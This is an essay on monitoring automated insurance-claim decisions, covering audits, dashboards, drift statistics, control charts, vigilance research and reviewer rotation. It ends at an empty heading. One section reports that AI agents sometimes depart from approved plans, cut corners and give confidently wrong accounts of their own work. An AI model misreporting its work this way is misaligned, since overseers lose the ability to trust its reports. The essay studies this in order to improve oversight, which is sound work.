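Nobody has established how many routine cases a week keep an adjuster's knowledge current, and the evidence gives only a rough guide. The simulator experiments measured effects that lasted for minutes. Schemes much smaller than 2 per cent are possible.

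| Reserved claims a day | Claims per person in 20 working days | Staff-time share | Added errors a day without comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 40 | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| 95 | 127 | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| 190 | 253 | 12.7% | 3.8 |

Two claims per person per day would take 2 per cent of staff time and give each adjuster 40 ordinary claims a month. That might be enough to notice that repair prices have risen, though not to spot a rare fault. My guess is that an experienced adjuster would learn more from the first 40 than from the next 200. The insurer could test this with a three-month trial like the one for audits, giving team members different numbers of claims.

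It probably makes sense for adjusters to do these claims in blocks. The five-minute spells in Jones's experiment had no lasting effect, while the ten-minute spells in earlier experiments did, and there is a hint that frequent switching does harm. An adjuster with two reserved claims a day could do all ten in 40 minutes, one morning a week. A block also makes it easier to compare one ordinary claim with the next. However, the insurer would get a worse sample of the week if all the claims came from Tuesday, so the program should draw them daily and hold only those that can wait.

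An insurer might also want reserved cases so that people can take over if the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the "classic" approach of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The claims team could not take over all the routine work, however well it practised, because even if all 15 people dropped their hard claims, they would get through only 1,500 of the 9,500 routine claims in a day. Practice would help them choose and handle the most urgent claims, but an insurer that needs a fallback for the full volume needs more people or a second system.

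### Should a customer get the worse decider?

Giving routine claims to people on purpose raises a moral objection. If the machine errs on 1 per cent of routine claims and people err on 3 per cent, a customer whose claim is reserved for a person faces three times the risk of a wrong decision, and the insurer has imposed that risk on her to keep its staff in practice. She didn't agree to it and probably doesn't know about it.

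The usual reply is that we accept something similar in medicine. Trainee surgeons operate on real patients, even though some would do better with the consultant, because otherwise there would be no consultants in 20 years. Everyone gains from the arrangement, and if the insurer picks claims by lot, everyone also has the same chance of getting the worse service. I find this only partly persuasive. A trainee has a supervisor who can step in before harm is done. We also know that surgeons need practice on patients, but we have seen only thin evidence that a small share of reserved cases preserves either attention or skill.

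The value of the labels doesn't clearly justify reserving cases either. In the audit example, misread invoices affected 19 claims a day. With 95 audits a day, the first of these claims would turn up in the sample after nearly six days on average. Adding 190 reserved claims a day would cut that to just over two days and spare about 66 customers, if staff always recognised the error. The insurer would need more than 14 such faults a year to make up for the 950 added errors. It could find the faults just as quickly by auditing 190 more claims a day, which would add no errors.

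So I think the objection succeeds for any task at which the machine is clearly better, unless there is a comparison before release. The comparison removes most of the objection's force, because the customer whose claim goes to a person then gets a more accurate decision than her neighbour whose claim doesn't. She may wait a little longer, and the neighbour might reasonably ask why his claim had only one decider. Giving every claim two would take far more people than the insurer has.

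The insurer can avoid even the delay by hiding the machine's answer from the adjuster during its ordinary audit. She works out a claim that the machine settled yesterday as if it were new, then sees what the machine decided. In the same 4 minutes, she gets practice on an ordinary claim and the insurer gets a label that the machine's answer hasn't influenced. If the machine was wrong, the insurer can correct the decision a day late. This is no longer strictly a reserved case, since the adjuster's answer doesn't decide the claim. She knows that no customer is waiting for it, and she can't easily ring the garage about a claim that is already closed. None of these experiments shows whether real responsibility makes people more attentive or teaches them more. Until someone shows that it does, the blind audit looks like the better option to try first.

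Hospitals can't do this as easily, because nobody should have a second colonoscopy just so a doctor can practise. The Polish centres could switch AI off on some days without asking patients for consent, partly because examinations with and without it were both routine care. That reasoning gets weaker as the evidence for AI gets stronger. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, which is a lot to withhold from a patient. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would have lost little if it had been switched off. A hospital could also try to preserve both the doctor's practice and the benefit of AI by running the AI silently while she searches a stretch of bowel, then showing her what it marked before she moves on.

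## Dashboards and drift reports

An adjuster who audits six ordinary claims a day may learn roughly what a burst pipe costs, but six claims are too few to show that the machine has begun to refuse three times as many storm claims. A *dashboard* can show this, because a program compiles its figures from the log of all 9,500 claims. A *drift report* is a regular written account of which figures have changed and, ideally, why. Both take far less time per claim than any form of review. But the log contains only what the machine received and decided, and a person can look at a table every morning without taking it in.

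### What the dashboard should show

Suppose the insurer handles three types of claim. After 20 working days, its dashboard might look like this:

| Claim type | Machine-handled | Sent to the team | Drafts the team changed | Errors found in audits | Estimated error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 95,000 | 3,000 | 15% | 6 of 950 | 0.6% (0.2–1.4%) |
| Water damage | 57,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 5 of 570 | 0.9% (0.3–2.0%) |
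| Storm | 38,000 | 3,000 | 25% | 8 of 380 | 2.1% (0.9–4.1%) |
| All | 190,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 19 of 1,900 | 1.0% (0.6–1.6%) |

The volumes show who decides what. The insurer would also want to see what share of each type the machine refused, since a reader would spot the storm refusals there.

The error rates come from the random audits and are not corrected for errors the auditors missed. They mean little without their intervals, since storm claims could be four times as error-prone as the average claim or no worse than it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported results into polished ones that no longer show their uncertainty. A dashboard that gave the storm error rate as 2.1 per cent without its interval would do this.

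The fourth column counts overrides, the cases in which a person changed the machine's draft. It covers only the hard claims, and even there a low count is ambiguous. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that if reviewers approve most drafts unchanged, the model may be very good or the reviewers may not really be checking. They suggest also tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how many seeded errors they catch. The insurer already has the catch rate from its planted claims, and should show it beside the override rate.

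The dashboard also needs a dated record of every change to the router's threshold, because a threshold change can be mistaken for a change in the model. Say a manager lowers the threshold to shorten the queue, so the team gets 400 claims a day instead of 500. The 100 claims that no longer reach the team are the easiest of the 500, and perhaps 10 of their drafts are wrong. The team then sees 90 wrong drafts among 400 claims, so the override rate rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent even though the model is the same. Ten more wrong decisions a day also go straight to customers.

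### When the claims change, and when the right answer changes

After a wet autumn, the insurer gets more storm claims. Each claim deserves the same decision as before, but the incoming cases have changed, which engineers often call *data drift*. If a court then ruled that "storm damage" includes damage from a neighbour's falling tree, the claims would look just as they did last month, but some of the machine's refusals would now be wrong. Engineers call this *concept drift*.

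In symbols, *P*(*x*) is how common each kind of claim *x* is, and *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the right decision for a claim of that kind. The wet autumn changes *P*(*x*), and the court changes *P*(*y*|*x*). Any figure computed from the log alone depends only on which claims arrive and what the machine does with them. If only *P*(*y*|*x*) changes, those figures stay the same, including the machine's reported confidence in its refusals, however many claims the log contains.

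The insurer can detect the effect of the ruling only if people work out the right answers for recent claims. Older answers can't reveal it because they follow the old rule, and an auditor who hasn't heard about the ruling will mark the machine's answers as correct. Complaints may give an early hint, but only from customers who know they were entitled to more.

Hospitals also often cannot compare a model's output with the truth, because nobody establishes the truth once the model has sorted the cases, according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) adds that when a model predicts a patient's future, the outcome has not happened yet. Many organisations therefore rely on users to report that a model is doing badly, which works poorly once nobody sees the cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’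 chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that if AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the usual audits of discrepancies between readers disappear. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

Where labels are scarce, organisations monitor the model's inputs instead. This catches some real changes, but an alert about inputs doesn't mean that decisions have suffered. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, used a model to predict which chronic patients were likely to be hospitalised, so that nurses could contact them first. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit then reran the model at three-month intervals up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. According to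 the paper, a shift in a more important input could have affected the risk score, which implies that this one had little effect.

That rerun is a good example for the insurer to follow. It shows whether the change that set off an alert matters, and it needs no new labels. But it can only detect changes in the machine's answers, so it would miss cases where the answers should have changed and didn't.

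### The population stability index

A drift report needs a way to say how far the mix of claims has moved. One common measure is the *population stability index*:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The sum runs over all the categories, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a category grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. Suppose storm claims rise from 20 to 30 per cent of the machine's work, while motor claims fall from 50 to 40 per cent.

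| Claim type | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Water damage | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storm | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

Analysts usually start to pay attention when the index reaches 0.1, so this change would not trigger an alert, even though storm claims have grown by half, from 38,000 a month to 57,000. Storm claims would have to reach about 33 per cent of the total, at the expense of motor claims, before the index passed 0.1. Some organisations use a higher threshold. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for small medical companies, gives 0.25 as an example of an alert level, which the index would reach only after storm claims had doubled.

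The shift still matters to the insurer. If the dashboard's error rates are right, the machine handles storm claims worst, and the change in mix alone raises the overall error rate from 1.0 to about 1.15 per cent. Small categories can change even more without affecting the index much. A type of claim that grows tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 per cent of the total, adds only about 0.04 to the index.

The alert level is therefore a judgement about how big a change must be to deserve attention, not a test of whether the change is real. With 190,000 claims in each month, chance would produce an index of about 0.00002, so 0.063 is certainly not due to chance. With few cases, chance alone can trigger an alert. Even if nothing has changed, the index averages about (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of categories and *n* and *m* are the numbers of cases in the two periods. A small office that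 compares two weeks of 95 claims each across ten categories should expect an index of about 0.19 from chance alone, and would get alerts most of the time.

For a large insurer, printing the shares beside the index makes more sense. "Storm claims up by half" is easier to understand than an index of 0.063, and anyone on the team can think of reasons for the increase.

### A control chart for audited errors

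The index can't detect a change in the right answer, so the insurer also has to watch the error rate from its audits. That rate varies by chance. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the team's weekly audit of 475 claims will find about five errors on average, but sometimes two and sometimes nine. Factories have long used *control charts* to separate this ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to use the same method for medical AI.

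An analyst plots the error rate each week and draws a limit above the usual rate *p*. The traditional limit is three standard deviations up:

*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 475, this comes to 2.4 per cent, or 11.3 errors, so the chart signals when auditors find 12 or more in a week. A lower limit would give the insurer earlier warnings but more false alarms. The table assumes that the machine's true error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, which adds 190 wrong decisions a day, and that auditors recognise half of all errors.

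| Signal | False alarms if nothing changes | Average time to signal after the rate doubles | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors in a week | One every 9 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 1,300 |
| 10 or more | One every 43 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 2,000 |
| 12 or more | One every 286 weeks | 4.1 weeks | 3,900 |
| Running total (below) | One every 330 weeks or so | 3.0 weeks | 2,900 |

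The traditional limit suits a factory that loses money whenever it stops the line. For the insurer, a false alarm takes a few hours of someone's time, while a late alarm leaves thousands of customers with wrong decisions. The insurer should probably set the limit at 10 and accept one false alarm a year.

The last row uses a *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which carries over results from earlier weeks. Each week the analyst adds the number of errors to a running total, subtracts 7, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The chart signals when the total reaches 6. If auditors find 9, 8 and 10 errors in successive weeks, the total goes to 2, 3 and 6, and the chart signals in the third week, although no week came near the traditional limit of 12. The chart detects the doubling about a week sooner than that limit does, with slightly fewer false alarms. According to *Federated artificial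 intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Prathapan and colleagues have used CUSUM charts to track AI performance over time.

Both charts are reliable only if auditors keep catching the same share of errors. If the machine's error rate doubles while tired auditors go from catching half of all errors to catching a quarter, the chart stays flat at 1 per cent. A fall in the rate could mean that the machine has improved or that the auditors are missing more errors. The score on planted claims helps distinguish the two, though 25 planted claims a week can reveal only a large change.

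### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

Doctors who use a diagnostic AI see its work one patient at a time. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in this position notice when the AI deteriorates. The 48 participants were 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using recommendations from what they understood to be an AI system. According to the instructions, it had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

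In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten. In those last ten trials, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half had to classify each sound and rate their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call the second procedure *cognitive forcing*, and the researchers expected it to help people resist bad advice.

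Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten trials to 58 per cent in the last ten. They didn't follow the AI blindly, or they would have scored zero at the end. But in the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, these unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. From the second block onwards, the advice made people's final answers less accurate than their unaided ones.

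People who formed an opinion first did about as well overall as those who did not, but in the last ten trials they scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the other group. The researchers had predicted the reverse. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but it does not support the idea that the technique protects people.

On scales from 1 to 5, participants' average confidence in their own final answers gradually fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

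Only 6 of the 48 (12.5 per cent) volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said it had become less reliable.

The test was artificial. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue may explain some of the decline, and the mismatched images make the last block hard to interpret. Participants could not examine the patient or look at a chart. A real AI system would seldom go from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice. But doctors in practice sometimes learn how a case turned out, which these participants never did.

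The result supports monitoring in aggregate mainly because of that lack of answers. Each participant had only a private impression of ten sounds at a time, but someone who pooled the answers could have seen the collapse without knowing any correct diagnosis. Suppose unaided participants were right three-quarters of the time and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would then have disagreed with the AI's on about 30 per cent of sounds in the first block and 75 per cent in the last. The claims team can get the same signal from blind audits. The program should count the adjuster's first answer, since the experiment shows how readily people abandon it.

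Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to track shifts across many patients, because they are better placed to do so than a doctor under time pressure. This is a sensible inference from the failure of individuals. But nobody in the experiment saw a dashboard, so it doesn't show that a person looking at a chart of disagreements would have noticed the rise, understood it and switched the system off.

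### Do summaries make people aware?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, people detect it, and they interpret it correctly. These resemble Endsley's levels of situation awareness. A dashboard by itself meets only the first condition. It shows the rise in storm refusals, but an adjuster still has to notice the rise and work out whether the cause is the weather, a software update or a lowered threshold.

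Gaube and colleagues consider which signals to show, and in what form, an open problem. They cite, among other work on new forms of oversight, an empirical study by Ranjani Narayanan and Karen Feigh (2026) of how abstracting information affects people who supervise decision-making teams. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, likewise says that designers still need to find displays that reveal concept drift, including to readers who aren't used to charts.

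Hospitals would be the natural place to test dashboards, but few have reached that stage. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most institutions described improvised methods, and one recalled that five years earlier nobody monitored anything. The Mayo Clinic is well ahead of them, with 17 of its own algorithms in use in radiology, and has recently increased its monitoring of them. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few others have reported practical experience. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such monitoring leaves hospital staff better informed about what the AI is doing.

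The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking AI agents' work, and it is discouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how to present the steps an agent has taken. A new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. A dashboard could well have the same effect, and managers who get a clear weekly chart may feel that they know what is going on and stop asking questions.

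Confidence was an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Its 36 participants were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found the defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. So an insurer that records how often staff open the dashboard will learn very little about how aware they are.

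All these studies concern single pieces of work, and aggregate figures covering thousands may be easier to use well. The insurer can test this with little effort by replaying old data. An analyst takes the logs from a month when something went wrong, removes the dates, and shows staff the dashboard one day at a time. She records when each of them notices the problem and what they think caused it. She also replays a few months in which nothing went wrong, to see how often staff raise false alarms.

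### Averages, subgroups and alert fatigue

A figure for the whole stream can hide a sharp rise in errors in a small part of it. Suppose the machine starts to mishandle storm claims from one region, which make up 190 of its 9,500 claims a day, and the share of them in which an auditor would find an error rises from 1 to 20 per cent. The error rate across all audited claims rises only from 1.0 to about 1.4 per cent, and a chart with a limit of 12 errors a week would take more than six months, on average, to signal.

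If the region had its own row, the insurer would probably notice within a few weeks. But rows for small groups produce false alarms. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alert whenever accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10 percentage points. At the insurer, a group of this size gets only nine or ten audits a week. One error in nine audits puts the group's error rate at 11 per cent and sets off the alert, while with ten audits it takes two errors. If the dashboard has ten such rows, and each gets nine audits about half the time, at least one will set off the alert in about four weeks out of ten, even if the machine has not changed.

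Over a year of 50 working weeks, that makes about 23 false alerts. If the machine develops two real faults in that time, roughly one alert in 12 is real. People who investigate the first dozen and find nothing will reasonably start closing the rest unread. This is called *alert fatigue*, and the prevalence effect makes the problem worse.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends more than a dozen indicators, including missing data, override rates, user response times and the volume of alerts. Each is reasonable, but each brings its own false alarms, so it would be better to display many figures and attach alerts to very few. For small groups, the insurer can add up several weeks of audits before it applies any rule, and require at least three errors.

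Someone also has to be responsible for each alert. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends naming that person and agreeing "stop rules" in advance. At the insurer, a stop rule might send all storm claims to people if the audited error rate on those claims passes 5 per cent. The whole team could handle only 1,500 routine claims a day, so it would need to know beforehand which claims could wait.

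No set of rows will cover every group, since the next fault may affect a combination that nobody thought of. The dashboard can partly make up for this by listing the week's audited errors, of which there are only about five, individually under the totals. If four of them are storm claims from the same region, a reader can see that pattern, which an average would not show.

### Reports written by the system being watched

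If an insurer uses the same language model to decide claims and write the drift report, the report may repeat the model's mistakes. A model that misreads repair invoices will count them under the wrong heading, and one that assigns high confidence to its wrong refusals will describe them as routine.

Software developers already rely on such accounts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Several read the agent's plan instead of checking what it had done, because reading a plan takes much less effort than reviewing code. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Another skimmed the agent's closing summary of its changes and was satisfied if the work looked right "based on what it said".

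An agent can depart from its plan, though. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent may misunderstand the goal when it makes the plan, and may lose information or cut corners when it carries the plan out. A developer who approves a good plan has checked only for the first problem. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that the agent's explanations of its own reasons were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that it sounded just as confident as usual when they were.

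The interviews show how these developers work, but not how often their practices let errors through. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, for which a plan may be a decent guide. Some developers were more careful, including one who read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system.

The insurer should separate the figures from the prose. An ordinary program should count claims and refusals directly from the log, and human auditors should supply the error rates. A language model can then draft a paragraph about the figures, provided that they appear beside it and someone checks the draft against them. The machine should not estimate its own error rate from its confidence scores, because the audits are meant to test those scores.

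### What a dashboard costs

Most of the work doesn't depend on the number of claims, so dashboards suit large operations. These figures are guesses for an insurer of this size. An analyst spends 40 working days building the dashboard, then one day a month maintaining it and writing the drift report. The insurer uses the dashboard for two years, and all 15 people read it for five minutes a day. Two alerts a week need investigating, and each takes three hours.

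| Activity | Minutes a day | Staff-time share |
|---|---|---|
| Building, spread over two years | 32 | 0.5% |
| Maintenance and drift report | 20 | 0.3% |
| Reading | 75 | 1.25% |
| Investigating two alerts a week | 72 | 1.2% |
| Total | 199 | 3.3% |

The number of alerts is the figure most likely to grow too large. Investigating ten alerts a week would by itself take 6 per cent of staff time, about as much as the daily audit.

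The insurer could save most of the reading time by giving the job to one person, but then only that person would know about the storm refusals. A weekly 15-minute meeting for everyone would take an average of 45 minutes of combined staff time a day, less than the daily reading, and people could explain to one another what the figures mean. For example, an adjuster who has just spoken to three roofers may know at once why repair costs have jumped.

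Auditors can also learn at a meeting what became of the errors they found. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback made any difference. They liked new features that let them filter conversations and share them with colleagues, but they still had doubts because they rarely saw the assistant change as a result of their feedback. Eight tutors are a small sample, but their complaint is easy to believe, and it would take almost no effort to add a line to the drift report such as "invoice fault found on Monday, fixed on Thursday, 112 claims corrected".

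The total of 3.3 per cent excludes the audits, which take another 6.3 per cent and supply the error rates. If an insurer cut the audits to free resources for the dashboard, it would still have plenty of figures, but none of them would reflect a change in what the correct answer is.

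## Rotating reviewers

The audits behind a dashboard's error rates depend on people, who tire during a shift and settle into habits over months. Managers often respond by rotating staff, but they use "rotation" for three different practices. Reviewers may take short turns at a demanding task to limit fatigue. They may switch to another type of case, or between working with and without the AI's help, to learn more of what the organisation handles. Or a new reviewer may replace the current one to provide an independent judgment.

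Short turns can at best keep a person attentive to the cases she reviews. Moving between kinds of work could add to her overview, and a replacement may question what her predecessor had come to accept. But the claims team will still see none of the 9,500 machine-handled claims unless the rotation includes audits or reserved claims.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on long watches missed signals. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the two-hour session went on, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*, but short breaks restored their performance. In later experiments the decline often appeared after 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance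 in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). Unlike the prevalence effect, the vigilance decrement depends on how long someone has been looking.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss more the longer they inspect things. Concentrating may use up a limited mental resource, or monotony may let the mind wander. A busier queue should make exhaustion worse but relieve monotony, so the two theories make opposite predictions. More recently, Rubinstein proposed that people who inspect things for a long time save effort by working faster and reporting fewer suspicions.

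### The 20-minute rule

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires airports in the European Union to limit how long screeners look at X-ray images. People who screen cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and then review none for at least 10 minutes. During that break from images, they can search bags by hand or help passengers. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. The Commission has since amended the regulation, which remains in force in a version consolidated in March 2026.

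*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who believes the limit came from laboratory work on vigilance. The limit does not come from research on X-ray images, and the laboratory work may be a poor guide to screening them, because a bag's image stays on the screen until the screener decides, whereas someone who looks away from Mackworth's dial for a second can miss the signal for good.

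In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), 71 professional screeners examined simulated cabin baggage for 60 minutes. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Neither group got worse over the hour at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the breaks made no difference to performance. But the screeners without breaks reported more distress, which could matter over months of such work.

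Each screener did the test twice. Half the bags contained a weapon or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. Even one in eight is far more than at an airport, so the experiment may have been less monotonous than the real job. In the one-in-eight session, the screeners also became more reluctant to report a threat after the first 20 minutes, whether or not they took breaks.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then studied the question at a working airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners either to keep to the 20-minute rule or to continue for up to 60 minutes, stopping earlier if they felt tired. Their analysis covers 41 screeners and more than 436,000 images. Sessions averaged 21 minutes under the rule and 35 minutes in the other group, yet the two groups caught almost the same share of projected fake threats (85.7 and 85.5 per cent). The longer sessions did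 not raise reported distress either.

Detection did fall during the longer sessions when images came quickly. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94 per cent to 92 after 20 minutes and to 87 after 30. It stayed level at a slower pace.

This counts against monotony as the main cause, since boredom should do the most harm when there is little to look at. Exhaustion would explain the fall in detection, but not why screeners also got faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Rubinstein's theory fits best. However, Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the rejected bags were harmless, so they couldn't separate growing reluctance from a real loss of ability.

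Because screeners could stop when they liked, the longest sessions may have come from people who still felt alert. This bias is probably small, as screeners ended only 129 of 1,170 sessions early for reasons of their own. Most surveyed screeners found it hard to continue after 30 to 40 minutes, and Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider a limit in that range. The researchers also found that differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. An airport that wants to catch more weapons may therefore gain more from selecting and training screeners than from changing how long they work without a break.

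The insurer has little reason to copy the rule. An auditor spends 4 minutes on one routine claim, while a busy screener looks at more than 20 bags in that time. If all 15 people share the daily audit, each spends only 25 minutes on it. Short turns make more sense for people who approve an agent's commands, because that work goes much faster than auditing and testers who had already answered many prompts caught fewer of the dangerous ones.

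The time the insurer loses to rotation depends on what reviewers do between turns. If they switch to other useful work, it loses only the time it takes to switch. If they rest for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of reviewing, it loses a third of their time.

### Waiting for something to do

Time at the desk may be the wrong thing to limit for someone who supervises a machine and rarely has to act. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance during a supervisory task* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers watched a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever it made a significant change to the flight settings, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule. These changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

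People responded roughly a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest. They also moved their eyes around the display less after a long wait. Over the 90 minutes they blinked more often and for longer, but they became no slower or less accurate.

The sample was small, and the volunteers were not in a real cockpit. They also had a short break halfway through, which may have helped. Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which nobody answered, and those may have included the worst lapses of attention. Still, the result suggests that a fresh supervisor with nothing to do will soon lose focus, as the last one did. Giving her something to decide may help more than relieving her sooner.

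Managers could also rotate reviewers according to how alert they are. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, used brain signals to classify changes in the vigilance of ten professional air traffic controllers, with up to 84 per cent accuracy. Letting people stop when they feel tired, as the airport did, requires no brain recording. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer a break or a different job when she misses a planted case. At the insurer, each person gets a planted claim only once every three days, which is far too seldom to catch an afternoon's fatigue.

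### Moving between kinds of work

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They cite the simulator experiment in which ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring, and a study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Neither study moved staff between kinds of cases, so neither shows that doing so would improve anyone's overview.

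Direct evidence for that is scarce. Campion, Cheraskin and Stevens (1994), in *Career-Related Antecedents and Outcomes of Job Rotation*, studied finance staff at a pharmaceutical company and linked rotation to the skills staff felt they had gained. These self-ratings don't show that staff understood the whole process better, let alone that they would notice when part of it failed.

There is somewhat better reason to think that people who oversee AI want variety. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 experienced graders. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every test, which they found inefficient, and some felt bored or tired even within the 20 minutes.

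Faas and colleagues suggest giving overseers a varied mix of cases, with different exercises, answer lengths and types of mistake. This would provide some of the variety of rotation without moving anyone to another job. Their participants also wanted to share odd answers with colleagues, and one group designed a "Board of Shame" to do this. Such a board would take almost no effort to set up. The workshops collected participants' wishes and did not test whether variety helps people catch errors.

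At the insurer, rotating reviewers between motor, water-damage and storm claims would show them more kinds of difficult claim. A reviewer who has handled both water-damage and storm claims might notice that a builder who inflates water-damage bills also repairs storm damage. But she still wouldn't learn what an ordinary claim looks like.

The audit is a better job to rotate because it samples from all the work the machine handles. It nearly fills a working day. All 15 people can share it, or they can take turns doing all of it for a week or a month each, and the choice affects what they learn.

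| How the team divides the audit | Ordinary claims each auditor sees | Chance that one auditor sees the invoice fault at least twice in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, every day | 127 a month | 34% |
| One person for a week | 475 every 15 weeks | 68% |
| One person for a month | 1,900 every 15 months | 89% |

The last column uses the earlier example of 19 misread invoices a day and assumes that auditors recognise the error whenever they see it. When everyone shares the audit, the misread invoices usually go to different people, and each person may dismiss theirs as a one-off.

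Monthly turns, however, leave people without ordinary claims for 14 months at a time and make auditing a tedious full-time job. Sharing the work daily keeps everyone's knowledge more current. If the team also reviews the dashboard's list of audited errors at its weekly meeting, it gets most of the benefit of a single auditor, so daily sharing looks like the better choice. If the team finds the switching disruptive, weekly turns are a reasonable compromise.

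### What a change of stream costs

Suppose all 15 reviewers change stream every month and work 10 per cent slower for the first three of the month's 20 working days. The staff-time share is:

10% × 3 ÷ 20 = 1.5 per cent

That is 1,800 minutes a month, enough to decide 150 hard claims. The result depends heavily on how quickly people adapt. If they work 20 per cent slower for ten days while adapting, the time lost rises to 10 per cent, more than the daily audit takes.

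Moving only five people each month would reduce the 1.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Each person would then spend three months in a stream, and two-thirds of the reviewers there would always have at least a month's experience of it. Newcomers could ask these colleagues for help, whereas if everyone moved at once, they would all be new to the stream.

Reviewers may also make more mistakes while they learn. The team decides 1,500 hard claims in three days. If its error rate rises from 5 to 7 per cent over that period, 30 more customers a month get a wrong decision. These errors don't appear in the staff-time share, and the insurer will find them only if it also audits human decisions.

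The calculation also leaves out the expertise lost through rotation. An adjuster who investigates suspected fraud for one month in three may never learn what a colleague knows after ten years of doing little else. The insurer could leave a few specialists where they are and rotate everyone else. It should then have someone work alongside each specialist from time to time, or it will lose her knowledge when she leaves.

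### Handing over unfinished work

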